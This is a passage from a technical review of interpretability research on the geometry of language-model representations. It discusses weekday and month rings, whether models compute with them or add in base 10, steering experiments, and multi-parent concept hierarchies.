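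For GPT-2 small, they divided about 25,000 latents at layer 7 into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly 500 of them. Three groups showed a circular arrangement in the right order: the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B had 65,536 latents at layer 8, too many for the same clustering algorithm, so they linked each latent's direction to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a group. They inspected around 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 resulting groups and found the days and months again, but nothing else that was clearly irreducible.

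The Mistral plots also included related words that are not names of days or months. Tokens for "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" fell between December and January. The weekday group stayed together under moderate changes to the clustering threshold, though a very low threshold merged all the latents and a very high one separated them.

The two indices helped narrow the search in GPT-2, but they did not single out the rings. Engels and colleagues averaged each index over four planes and ranked the 1,000 groups by *S* × (1 − *M*). The weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. With another way of combining the indices, the months fell to 105th. Some groups near the top had no obvious shape, including one for the word "such" and one for the letter "B". Engels and colleagues do not know why they found so few interpretable examples. They may have failed to recognise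 some shapes, the clustering may have missed others, or multi-dimensional features may be rare.

The weekday ring, at least, also appears without the autoencoder. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and applied PCA directly to the activations on the weekday token. A ring appeared in the top two components at many layers but not all.

### Shapes in Llama 3.1 8B

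Bhalla and colleagues started with concepts that vary continuously. They wrote a prompt template for most of them, recorded the activations at the last token in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, and looked for a shape in the principal components.

| Concept | Reported shape | Number of texts | What varies in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | bowl | about 900 | a colour's hex code |
| Temperature | line | 150 | degrees Fahrenheit |
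| Age | line | 99 | a person's age in years |
| Day | circle | 420 | a weekday and a time |
| Year | helix | 199 | the year in a date |
| Country | tree | about 4,000 | latitude and longitude |
| Formality | line | 1,000 | sentences from an existing dataset |
| Sentence length | line | 5,000 | sentences from Wikipedia |
| Political bias | one-dimensional | varies | statements, some written by GPT-5 |

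The age prompts all end with the same token, the full stop after "years old", so the differences between activations come from what the model has carried forward from the number. Bhalla and colleagues also steered along the shapes for temperature, age, year and colour, as they had for weekdays, and the output again changed smoothly.

The circle, the helix and the bowl are evidence against a tree, because no tree can reproduce them. A tree can reproduce the distances along a straight line exactly, so the distances for temperature and age would depart from a tree only as far as their lines bend. These two examples still show that a feature can be continuous. The country prompts produced what Bhalla and colleagues call a hierarchical tree. This may partly reflect the template, which asks for the country at each pair of coordinates and so encourages grouping places by country.

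Researchers have reported many other examples. Engels and colleagues cite a finding that the vectors GPT-2 uses to mark a token's position in the text form a helix. Bhalla and colleagues cite work in which one polar coordinate system encodes both whether two words are syntactically related and how. They also cite hierarchical, tree-shaped representations in a genomics model.

### Distance along the curve

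A plot may show that neighbouring points have similar meanings without showing how the distance between points relates to their difference in meaning. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, propose a theory of this relation. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two of them. The distance could be the path length in a tree, the gap between two years, or the number of days between two dates by the shorter way round the calendar.

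Their theory assumes that each value has exactly one direction in activation space, and that the direction changes continuously with the value. A cycle of values must then produce a closed loop and a range of values an open curve, although either can bend. It also assumes that for values close together, the cosine similarity of their directions depends only on the distance *d* between the values:

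cosine similarity = *g*(*d*²), with *g*′(0) < 0.

From these assumptions, Modell and colleagues prove that

length along the manifold = √(−2*g*′(0)) × length through the values.

Two vectors of length 1 have a squared straight-line distance of 2 minus twice their cosine. When the distance *d* between two values is small, the cosine of their vectors is about 1 + *g*′(0)*d*², so the straight-line distance between the vectors is about √(−2*g*′(0)) × *d*. A long path is made of many small steps with this same factor, so distance along the curve is proportional to distance between the values, even where the curve bends and the straight-line distance is shorter.

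Modell and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 represents years in calendar order, using the same autoencoder latents as Engels and colleagues. They linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route from 1900 to every other year. The rank correlation between route length and calendar order was above 0.99. The "circular" years must therefore lie on an open curve that looks like a ring when viewed in a suitable plane. On a closed ring, the shortest route from 1900 would lengthen until about 1950 and then shorten again, giving a correlation near zero.

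The years were in the right order along the curve, but later years were further apart than earlier ones. Modell and colleagues got a much better fit by replacing each year with log(2019 − year), 2019 being the year of GPT-2's release. Distance along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distance on this new scale, where the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910. The researchers chose the scale after finding that calendar years did not fit, so the high correlation describes the curve but does not confirm a prediction.

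Modell and colleagues' other two examples, dates and colours, come from an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. Both formed loops. For dates, distance along the loop correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between them, while the fit for colours was weaker. To get these fits, they had to keep only the first few principal components, and they report that the discarded ones often had clear structure too. One false link between distant parts of a curve also creates a shortcut that distorts the estimated distances, and they say such links often have to be removed by hand.

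Even the loops that close are not flat. Modell and colleagues replotted the days and months from Mistral 7B in three dimensions, and both loops rose and fell along the third component, which the earlier two-dimensional plots did not show. Modell and colleagues suggest that this bending is useful to the model because each layer relies heavily on linear operations. A linear operation on a flat ring of months can compute only quantities that rise and fall once a year. A quantity that peaks twice a year, such as a month's closeness to an equinox, needs extra dimensions.

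### Word statistics that produce a ring

A ring can also arise without any calculation about dates. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words. They represented each stretch of text as a list of ones and zeros marking which of these words it contained, then trained an autoencoder to compress and rebuild the lists. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it has fewer internal dimensions than inputs. It receives no information about word order.

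If *f*ᵢ is 1 when word *i* is present and *w*ᵢ is the vector that the autoencoder assigns to it, the reconstruction of that word is

ReLU( ‖*w*ᵢ‖² *f*ᵢ + Σ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ) *f*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ ),

where the sum runs over all other words, *b*ᵢ is a constant and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The usual account of superposition, the packing of many features into few dimensions, treats the sum as interference that training should minimise. But when words tend to occur together, the interference can help. "December" raises the estimate for "Christmas", for example. In 81% of the test samples that contained "Christmas", the autoencoder reconstructed it better with the surrounding words than without them.

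Months have cyclic correlations in this text, since January appears with December and February more often than with August. PCA on the raw lists, before any training, arranges the months in a ring. The vectors the autoencoder learned with 1,000 dimensions form the same ring. Prieto and colleagues found that weekdays formed a ring in a different collection of web text.

Bhalla and colleagues credit a more general result to Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), whose paper *Symmetry in Language Statistics Shapes the Geometry of Model Representations* traces the curved geometry of representations to symmetries in language statistics. For example, suppose the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are around the year. Shifting every month forward by one then leaves the table of correlations unchanged, so its principal components are waves around the year. If the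 correlations fall smoothly with distance, the strongest waves, apart from a component that all months share, are a sine and a cosine with one cycle per year, which form a ring when plotted against each other.

The next strongest pair of waves would have two cycles per year, so a third component would rise and fall twice around the ring. Prieto and colleagues found that the months in their autoencoder rise and fall in the third component. The bend in Mistral 7B could have the same origin, and if so, it would not need to be explained by what later layers compute. The evidence so far does not distinguish between the two explanations.

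For word statistics to produce a ring, the network must also have few dimensions relative to the number of features. In an artificial version with 12 cyclically correlated features, Prieto and colleagues found a ring when the autoencoder had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it placed the features in opposite pairs, and with twelve it made them all perpendicular. The months in the Wikipedia data also became nearly perpendicular as they enlarged the autoencoder, while Roman numerals, which are rarer, stayed in order at larger sizes. A small transformer also arranged the months in a ring, but its task was to list the words that had appeared so far, which is closer to the autoencoder's task than to predicting the next token.

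### How far the co-occurrence objection reaches

These results suggest that the month ring may consist of 12 ordinary one-dimensional features, one for each month's name, whose directions form a ring only because neighbouring months share contexts. Prieto and colleagues conclude that a ring need not conflict with the linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues' indices cannot rule out separate month features, because they measure only how points are distributed. Twelve evenly spaced points on a circle get the same scores whether the model treats them as separate words or as positions in a cycle.

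The objection weakens the inference from the ring to the claim that the model has a single variable for the time of year. The ring is still present in the geometry. Its distances violate the four-point condition, and a tree-building method has to cut it somewhere. The objection doesn't favour trees either, because Nava and Wyart also explain hierarchical geometry by co-occurrence.

Co-occurrence also cannot explain every such shape. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict which of eight compass directions leads from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the data contained no correlations between cities that could produce a map, but the network still learned one. A linear probe trained on some cities predicted the coordinates of others with an *R*² of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. When Prieto and colleagues kept only the directions in the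 network's representations that encoded the coordinates, the network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed those directions, it fell to 22%. They found a similar result for the circles that a network learns when it adds numbers modulo 113.

They call the coordinates value-coding features, because a direction encodes a quantity, and contrast them with presence-coding features, which record whether something, such as a word, is present. To tell the two kinds apart, they propose checking whether a shape matches the pattern of co-occurrence. This test works in the city task, but it can't settle the case of months in a language model, because the names of months follow a cycle both in meaning and in the text. Interventions provide more direct evidence. Engels and colleagues found that moving an activation around the weekday ring changed the model's answers to questions about dates.

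Co-occurrence may explain the colour bowl in Llama 3.1 8B less easily than it explains the months. Most of the roughly 900 hex codes probably appear together in text very rarely, and the activations come from the same final word in every prompt. But the names of similar colours occur together, and the prompt leads the model to predict a colour name, so co-occurrence could still contribute.

### Chosen words, prompts and planes

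Only the search by Engels and colleagues gives any indication of how common these shapes are. It found three among about 500 groups in GPT-2 and two among about 2,000 in Mistral 7B. These are not reliable rates, because the clustering may miss shapes or divide one shape among several groups. The nine concepts in Llama 3.1 8B are even weaker evidence of frequency, because Bhalla and colleagues selected most of them for varying along a continuous scale.

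Templates also make a shape easier to see. If 99 prompts differ only in a person's age, age must account for most of the variation between their activations, so PCA will put it in the leading components. The same curve might account for a tiny part of the variation in ordinary text, so the template shows only that the model can produce it.

The words researchers include can change the shape they find. Modell and colleagues took colour names from a public survey and removed those with low saturation or high brightness, names that were not obviously colours, and some outliers. The remaining colours formed a loop of hues. This loop may be one band of the bowl that Bhalla and colleagues found, but the two groups used different models and prompts.

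Engels and colleagues chose which planes to display their rings in, usually those of the second and third principal components. They leave out the first because it tracks how strongly the group of latents fires, which appears in the plot as distance from the centre. They describe the whole shape as closer to a cone than a ring. Someone who looks at enough planes could eventually find a ring by chance.

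Chance is not a plausible explanation for the calendar order of the months, at least. If we ignore direction and starting point, seven points have 360 possible cyclic orders, so seven random points have about a 1 in 60 chance of falling into the order of the week in at least one of the six planes formed by pairs of four components. Twelve months have nearly 20 million possible orders, so looking at several planes cannot account for their order. The choice of plane can still affect the apparent shape, because a flat plot can hide a bend or make the two ends of an open curve seem to meet.

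## Is the ring of weekdays continuous, and does the model compute with it?

A plot of the seven weekdays in cyclic order doesn't show whether the model uses that arrangement, for example by moving two places round the ring to work out which day comes two days after Monday. It also doesn't show whether the points between the days mean anything. If they do, the ring represents a continuous quantity such as time, rather than just seven separate points that happen to lie on a circle. The two questions are independent, because a model could calculate with seven isolated points, or have a continuous ring that its later layers don't use.

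### Moving a day round the ring

To test whether the model computes with such rings, Engels and colleagues gave it calendar questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They paired each of seven days with seven durations, for 49 weekday prompts, and each of twelve months with twelve durations, for 144 month prompts.

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
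|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get about 7 weekday questions and 12 month questions right. GPT-2 therefore has both rings but cannot answer the questions, so a model can have a ring without being able to calculate with it. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also failed when the same problems were written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7, so their success on the weekday and month questions does not come from a general skill at modular arithmetic.

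To find out whether the two larger models use the ring, Engels and colleagues changed the day or month in the activation and checked whether the answer changed to match. They took the activations on the weekday token at one layer, kept the five leading principal components, and trained a linear probe to map day number *a* to the point

(cos(2π*a*/7), sin(2π*a*/7)).

To turn Monday into Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point on this circle. They also replaced the part of the activation outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts, which removes other traces of Monday that later layers might have used. They then compared the logits of the old and new answers. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores into probabilities.

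For comparison, they copied in either the whole activation from a prompt that actually said Thursday or only its five leading components. In the early layers, changing the position on the circle had almost as much effect as copying the whole activation, and usually more than copying the five components. The comparison with the five components is a little uneven, because copying only those left traces of Monday in the rest of the activation.

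The result does not depend on fitting a circle to these particular prompts. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues also used the plane they had found by clustering dictionary directions. They measured the average logit difference between the old answer and the new one, where a more negative number means a stronger switch to the new answer. At layer 8, the difference was −2.01 with this plane and −2.58 with the fitted circle's plane. When they applied both layer-8 planes at layer 6, the plane from the dictionary still gave −2.32, while the fitted one gave 0.03, which means no switch.

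They also moved activations to points inside and outside the circle. At layer 5 of Mistral 7B, the answers suggested that a point's angle around the circle determines which day the model processes as the one in the question.

These interventions are good evidence that later layers read the day from the ring's plane, but they do not show how the model adds two days to Monday. The model would pass the test whether it rotated Monday's point by two sevenths of a turn or identified the day as Monday and looked up the answer in a table.

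### Adding in base 10

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) argue in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition to calculate with months, rather than rotating around a circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Small networks trained only on modular addition, by contrast, do calculate with circles.

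They first looked for where the addition happens. For each part of a question, such as the month, they trained a subspace (a small set of directions) so that copying it from one prompt to another changed only that part. If the subspace for the month works, copying it from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December. Eight dimensions were enough for weekdays and months. On the last token of the prompt, they could swap the day and the duration separately just before the neurons of layer 18 acted. Just afterwards, swapping either one mostly failed, but they could swap the answer. The pattern was much the same for questions about hours and for ordinary sums such as 6 + 8.

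If the model rotated a day round the week, we would expect to find the weekly ring at the step where it combines the day and the duration. Feucht and colleagues repeated the circular probe of Engels and colleagues and found the ring on the weekday token across layers. On the last token, they could not find it reliably until layers 22 to 25, several layers after that step.

The strongest evidence against rotation comes from copying activations between calendar questions and ordinary sums. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it normally answers month questions. When they instead copied the result of a question such as "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model gave the expected total (14 in this example) or that total plus 100 in over 60% of cases, and it never named a month.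 Questions with totals of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although the answer to both is September. Those totals are the same point on a ring of twelve months, so a rotation would not have distinguished them.

Circles still have a part in the addition, but they are not the circles of the calendar. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sums to recover

sin(2π*n*/*T*) and cos(2π*n*/*T*),

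where *n* is the total and *T* is the number of steps in one turn. The probes worked best for *T* = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. The total 14, for example, sits at position 4 on the circle of ten, position 4 on the circle of five and position 0 on the circle of two. None of these circles has 7 or 12 steps. Moving activations along them also changed the answers to calendar questions, as one would expect if the model used them there. The researchers had to exaggerate the change tenfold, however, which they take as a sign that other features also influence the answer.

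They traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer. Switching these off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86%.

Feucht and colleagues also point to the model's mistakes. If the model computed on a ring, going from November to March should be no harder than going from January to May. But with durations of up to 24 months, Llama 3.1 8B was always right when the starting month's number plus the duration was 12 or less, and right only 55% of the time when it was higher. This argument is weaker than the copying experiments, because Llama 3 8B got only one of 144 month questions wrong in the test by Engels and colleagues, even though 78 of them run past December. The two groups used different versions of Llama and different wording, and Engels and colleagues counted only the model's preference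 among valid answers. Any of these differences could explain why errors were common in only one of the tests.

Weekdays fit the account less well than months because they have no standard numbering. Some of the results make sense if Monday is 5, and others if Saturday is 0. Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how the model numbers the days, but are confident that it uses the addition neurons, because switching these off makes its weekday answers worse too.

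### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two sets of experiments mostly concern different steps. Engels and colleagues changed the day on the token where the question names it, and found that the effect faded at layers 15 to 17, when the model copies the day to the last token. Feucht and colleagues studied what happens on the last token after that. Put together, their results suggest this sequence in Llama 3.1 8B:

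| Token | Layers | What the activation represents |
|---|---|---|
| The weekday in the question | early and middle | the named day, on a ring |
| The last token | about 15 to 18 | the duration and the named day |
| The last token | from 18 | the total, as a number |
| The last token | from 22 to 25 | the answer, on a ring |

On this account, the model represents the day in the question on one ring and the day in the answer on another, and uses decimal addition to get from the first to the second. The ring has a causal role because it stores the day, but it does not carry out the addition. This conflicts with the suggestion by Engels and colleagues that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks, if we take that suggestion literally.

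We do not know how far this sequence extends to other models. Feucht and colleagues did not test Mistral 7B, the source of much of the evidence for the ring's causal role. They studied only forward addition, not questions such as "what month is four months before July?" They also did not work out how the model turns 14 into February.

### Early Monday and late Monday

Engels and colleagues describe the days in their first plots as clusters at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between adjacent days. To look for intermediate points, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", then projected the layer-30 activations onto the plane in which the plain weekday names vary most. The early version of each day lay closer to the day before, and the late version closer to the day after. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect. These shifts are consistent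 with a ring that represents the passage of time, but they could still be too small to represent the hour, or have no effect on what the model does.

Steering offers a second test. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B similar calendar questions and recorded the layer-28 activation on the last token. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a spline, a smooth curve, through the seven resulting centroids. They then moved activations from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the spline or in a straight line.

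Steering along the spline moved the model's probability through the days in calendar order, for example from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Steering in a straight line cut across the inside of the ring, and probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second spline through the model's average output for each day. Outputs departed from this second spline by a total of 0.34 with steering along the first spline and 0.93 with steering in a straight line. Distances along the two splines had a correlation of 0.99.

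They also chose outputs along the second curve and searched for activations that would produce them. These activations followed the ring more closely than a straight line did.

In these experiments, steering along the ring worked better than steering along a straight line, but the comparison was not quite fair. Straight-line steering replaced the entire activation, whereas steering along the ring changed only its 64 leading components, so part of the difference may come from how much of the original activation each method kept.

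These results are weaker evidence that the points between days mean anything. The curves of activations and outputs are each interpolated from seven averages, so between two days the researchers were comparing one interpolation with another. And by layer 28 of 32, the last token represents the answer the model is about to give. A point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday may therefore just split the probability between those two words rather than represent the midnight between them.

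### Seven spokes

*Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether the points between days are meaningful. It argues that for the ring to count as continuous, some natural inputs should produce activations between the days, and moving an activation there should affect the model as an intermediate value would. The main results come from Llama 3.1 8B, with further tests on Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL.

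They fitted the same kind of spline through seven centroids, this time for the weekday token at layer 2 in ordinary sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They chose ordinary sentences because a calendar question forces the model to name a day, and that alone could make the results look discrete. The model gave the seven day names together 74% of the probability at the answer position of the calendar questions, but only 2% at the end of the ordinary sentences.

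If *x* is the original activation, *c* the centroid of the day in the sentence and *σ*(*u*) a point on the spline, steering replaces *x* with

*x* + *σ*(*u*) − *c*.

Increasing *u* in equal steps moves the activation round the ring. When Gupta and colleagues did this at layer 2, the output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. At layer 28, it changed more smoothly. They found the same contrast on the calendar questions used by Wurgaft and colleagues when they steered the weekday token at layer 2 and the answer position at layer 28. The earlier result therefore holds, but only near the output, where few layers remain to sharpen the differences between positions on the ring.

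Gupta and colleagues then measured sensitivity directly using the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the layer-28 activation changes when each number in the layer-2 activation changes slightly. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, gives one measure of sensitivity across all directions. They computed this norm at points on the ring, inside it and outside it, and found seven minima, one at each weekday, each extending inwards and outwards as a spoke. Earlier research had found that models often respond weakly to small changes around natural activations and more strongly elsewhere, so the researchers take the minima as a sign of seven separate states.

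The size of the effect depends heavily on direction. The figures below give the sensitivity between days as a multiple of the sensitivity at the days themselves.

| Model | All directions | Along the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.12 | 3.71 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.30 | 6.68 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.01 | 1.34 |

The staircase pattern is strong along the ring in two of the models. Across all directions it is modest in those two, and GPT-2 XL has almost none of it. A staircase also doesn't prove that the representation is discrete, because later layers might round a continuous position to the nearest day. To tell which is happening, we need to know whether any inputs produce activations between the days.

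### Looking for something between the days

Time of day is the obvious candidate for filling the gaps between weekdays. Gupta and colleagues tested 22 different hours in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}". The activations varied with the hour and with the day in almost perpendicular directions, and 99.8% of the variation between the average activations for different hours lay outside the plane of the weekdays. Inside the plane, they found the shifts that Engels and colleagues had reported, with early hours closer to the previous day and late hours closer to the next. But the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while adjacent days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the gap between two days represented 24 hours, 6.3 degrees would represent about three hours, far too little to cover the range from early morning to late evening. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts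 of similar size.

These small shifts also had no visible effect on the model's predictions of time. Gupta and colleagues gave the model sentences that stop just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and moved the weekday's activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They also took the direction that separates "early" from "late" and removed the part that runs along the ring. A change of the same size along the remaining direction moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model represents the time of day at the weekday token, but not as a position round the ring.

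The space between two days might instead represent uncertainty about which is correct. The researchers wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and varied how strongly each sentence favoured one day. As the sentences became more evenly balanced, the activation moved inwards along one day's spoke instead of sideways towards the other day. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed. A plot of averages alone could still suggest intermediate states that no single sentence produces, because averaging activations near one day with activations near the other could give a point between the spokes.

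Wurgaft and colleagues report a compatible result in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. When they asked the model about longer durations, which made it less certain, the weekdays formed concentric circles. Position around the circle still corresponded to the day, and the other dimension varied with the model's uncertainty.

The uncertainty test is least informative for adjacent days, where it matters most, because their spokes are so close that the two groups of activations do not separate cleanly. Gupta and colleagues also took these readings at the full stop, although their measurements on web text show that the ring shrinks to about a tenth of its size at positions after the weekday.

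Their last test used natural text, in case something they had not thought of fills the gaps between weekdays on the ring. They collected 16-token excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday, used some to find the plane of the ring and analysed the other 32,799. At first, the days looked poorly separated, because activations for the same day had a typical scatter of 0.65 ring radii, not much less than the distance of 0.90 between adjacent days.

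Most of the blur came from the surrounding text. For each excerpt, the researchers replaced the final weekday with each of the other six, which gave seven versions with the same preceding words. They then subtracted the average of the seven to remove any shift that all the days share. The scatter fell to 0.23 ring radii, leaving seven distinct clusters. This subtraction preserves any rotation of the ring, because rotating seven points about their centre does not change their average. If words such as "late on the night of" turned every day towards the next one, the turn would still be visible. Gupta and colleagues found that context mainly shifted the whole arrangement and left its orientation nearly unchanged.

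### How strong the case for discrete days is

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the logits of the weekday names contribute substantially to the staircase. When they excluded those names from the output, the changes became smaller, but seven peaks remained. They also caution that nobody yet knows what causes regions of low sensitivity, or whether such regions reliably mark natural activations. Even if the model has a continuous path between Monday and Tuesday, a spline fitted through the seven centroids could miss it and cross a sensitive region instead. Gupta and colleagues reply that this would be a problem for anyone who steers along such splines.

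The evidence from time of day and natural text is stronger because it does not rely on sensitivity, but it covers only the tested inputs.

Discrete states are also unusually likely to be found for weekdays, because the language has seven names and no common word for a day between Tuesday and Wednesday. Colours, ages and temperatures vary continuously, and Gupta and colleagues leave such concepts to future work. Their results are a reason to test the other reported manifolds for continuity, but those manifolds could still pass.

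### What a loop test can establish

A loop test, such as persistent homology, starts from the distances between points. If the test finds a loop on which neighbouring points are consecutive days, it shows that the days are arranged in a cycle. Distances alone can't show whether the ring is continuous, because seven separate states on a circle can have exactly the same distances as seven samples from a continuous ring.

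Collecting more activations is not always enough to show whether the ring is continuous. In the web text, differences in context scattered the activations so widely that some would have fallen between the days even though they represented nothing intermediate. Pooling them could therefore make separate days look like a continuum. Comparing different weekdays in the same contexts removes most of this scatter, but testing for continuity still requires inputs with a known intermediate meaning and a check that the model treats them as intermediate.

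A loop test cannot show whether or how the model uses the ring. It would give the same result if the model rotated the ring, read from it before adding in base 10, or did not use it at all. Distinguishing these cases requires intervening on the activations.

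## What happens in the geometry when a concept has several parents?

A concept with two parents can produce a loop in a set of distances, as a cycle such as the week can. The loop arises because two routes lead from the concept to the broader one above both parents. Whale, for example, connects to animal through mammal and through sea animal. Whether these four concepts form a loop in a language model depends on how the model builds its vector for "whale". Finding the loop in a dictionary also depends on how the autoencoder divides that vector among its latents.

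### Graphs and lattices of concepts

To allow several parents, we can replace the tree with a directed graph, in which an arrow runs from each parent to each of its children. The only restriction is that following the arrows must never lead back to the starting concept, since otherwise mammal, for example, could be a kind of whale. A graph that meets this restriction is called a directed acyclic graph. "Acyclic" refers only to routes that follow the arrows, so animal, mammal, whale and sea animal still form a loop if we ignore the arrows' direction.

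Another way to order concepts is by their attributes. A concept's attributes are those that all its members share, and one concept lies below another if it has all of the other's attributes. The attributes that two concepts have in common define the closest concept above them, and their combined attributes define the broadest concept below them. A collection in which every pair of concepts has both is a lattice. For mammal and sea animal, the closest concept above is animal and the broadest one below is sea mammal.

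A graph of named concepts may lack some of the nodes that a lattice needs. Suppose whale and dolphin each have mammal and sea animal as parents. They then have two closest common ancestors, neither above the other. Adding a "sea mammal" node between them and those parents gives them a single closest common ancestor. Whale and dolphin now have one parent each, and sea mammal has two. The number of concepts with several parents therefore depends partly on which intermediate concepts have names.

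### Second parents in WordNet

Koeva and Hristov (2023), in *Resolving Multiple Hyperonymy*, counted the groups of synonyms in WordNet 3.0 that have more than one parent. They found 1,421 among 82,114 noun groups, or 1.7%. Nearly all of these have two parents, and one has five. Among verb groups, 31 of 13,767 have more than one parent.

Second parents affect more concepts than these counts suggest, because descendants inherit them. Person has two parents, organism and causal agent, so every kind of person in WordNet has at least two paths to the top of the hierarchy.

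But some of the 1,421 are not multiple inheritance in the sense used here. WordNet lists helium under both chemical element and noble gas, although noble gas already comes under chemical element. Koeva and Hristov delete the redundant link. They also separate concepts that always belong to both parents, such as spoon (cutlery and container), from those that may belong to either or both, such as knife (cutlery or weapon). Only a concept like spoon must have everything that each parent adds.

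Koeva and Hristov argue that a concept should have one true parent and that a second link usually expresses some other relation. They propose relabelling 431 links as "function" and 388 as "characteristic". The distinction is useful for a lexical database, but it does not determine the geometry of a model's features. A model could add a "container" direction to its vector for "spoon" whether "container" is a true parent of "spoon" or only describes its function.

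### The square

Let *g* be the vector for animal, *p* what mammal adds to it and *q* what sea animal adds. If whale simply adds both, the vectors are

animal = *g*, mammal = *g* + *p*, sea animal = *g* + *q*, whale = *g* + *p* + *q*.

When *p* and *q* are perpendicular and have length 1, these points are the corners of a square with sides of 1 and diagonals of √2, or about 1.414. The diagonals join whale to animal and mammal to sea animal. The three sums in the four-point condition are 2, 2 and 2.83. The two largest are not equal, so the distances do not fit a tree.

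The angle need not be exactly 90 degrees. At other angles, the points form a parallelogram, which fits a tree only if *p* and *q* are parallel, so that all four points lie on one line. Unequal lengths are a bigger problem in practice. If *q* has length 0.2, the sums are 0.4, 2 and 2.04, and a little noise could hide the difference between the last two.

In a single-parent hierarchy, each child adds its own offset, perpendicular to all the others. If whale's only parent is mammal, its vector is *g* + *p* + *r*, where *r* is whale's own offset. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two concepts is the sum of the squared lengths of the steps between them. The squared distances are therefore an exact tree metric, while the ordinary distances may only approximate one. The table gives both versions for animal, mammal, sea animal and whale, with *p*, *q* and *r* perpendicular and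 of length 1.

| What whale adds to animal | Sums of distances | Sums of squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| *p* + *q* (both parents) | 2, 2, 2.83 | 2, 2, 4 |
| *p* + *q* + *r* (both parents and its own offset) | 2.41, 2.41, 3.15 | 3, 3, 5 |
| *p* + *r* (mammal only) | 2, 2.73, 2.83 | 2, 4, 4 |
| *r* (neither parent) | 2.41, 2.41, 2.41 | 3, 3, 3 |

If whale has its own offset as well as its parents' offsets, the two largest sums of squared distances still differ by 2. If it has its own offset but not its parents', all three sums are equal and the distances fit a star. The model may still treat whales as mammals that live in the sea, but the distances don't show this.

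The choice of words can also hide the square, because the second parent is detectable only if the words include the ancestor or a substitute for it. If we leave out the broad concepts and measure only dog, cow, shark and whale, each with its own offset of length 1, the sums are 3.15, 3.73 and 3.73. These four fit a tree, with whale attached between the land mammals and the shark. If we replace cow with sparrow, the sums become 3.46, 3.46 and 4, and no tree fits. Sparrow is neither a mammal nor a sea animal, so it fills the corner that animal would otherwise occupy.

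### What the theory of Park and colleagues predicts

The theory of hierarchy that Park and colleagues tested on WordNet implies a version of the square. They prove that a parent's vector is perpendicular to the difference between child and parent. For whale, this gives one condition each for animal, mammal and sea animal. If *p* and *q* are perpendicular, the condition for mammal means that whale must contain exactly one *p*, and the condition for sea animal means that it must contain exactly one *q*. The only solutions are

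whale = *g* + *p* + *q* + *r*,

where *r* is perpendicular to the other three and may be zero.

Their framework also suggests that *p* and *q* should be perpendicular, because attributes that can vary freely should have perpendicular vectors. Being a mammal and living in the sea can vary freely, since dogs, whales, sharks and sparrows cover all four combinations.

Park and colleagues did not test this case. When a WordNet group had several parents, they used only one to compute the difference between child and parent. Nava and Wyart also kept only one parent per word, so neither experiment could have found a square of this kind.

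The single-parent results are still relevant because they show that the offsets behave as the theory requires. Park and colleagues worked with the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score next tokens. They first rescaled the space so that these vectors vary equally in every direction; the perpendicularity did not hold without this step. For each WordNet group with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary, they estimated a concept vector from 70% of the words. The other 30% mostly had the predicted component along that vector, while random words had almost none.

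They also added the vector that leads from plant to animal. This raised the logits of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average, but changed the logits of reptile words relative to mammal words by only −0.06. A similar test for a concept with two parents would add the offset for sea animal. The logit of "whale" should rise relative to that of "dog", while the difference between the logits of "dog" and "sparrow" should stay the same.

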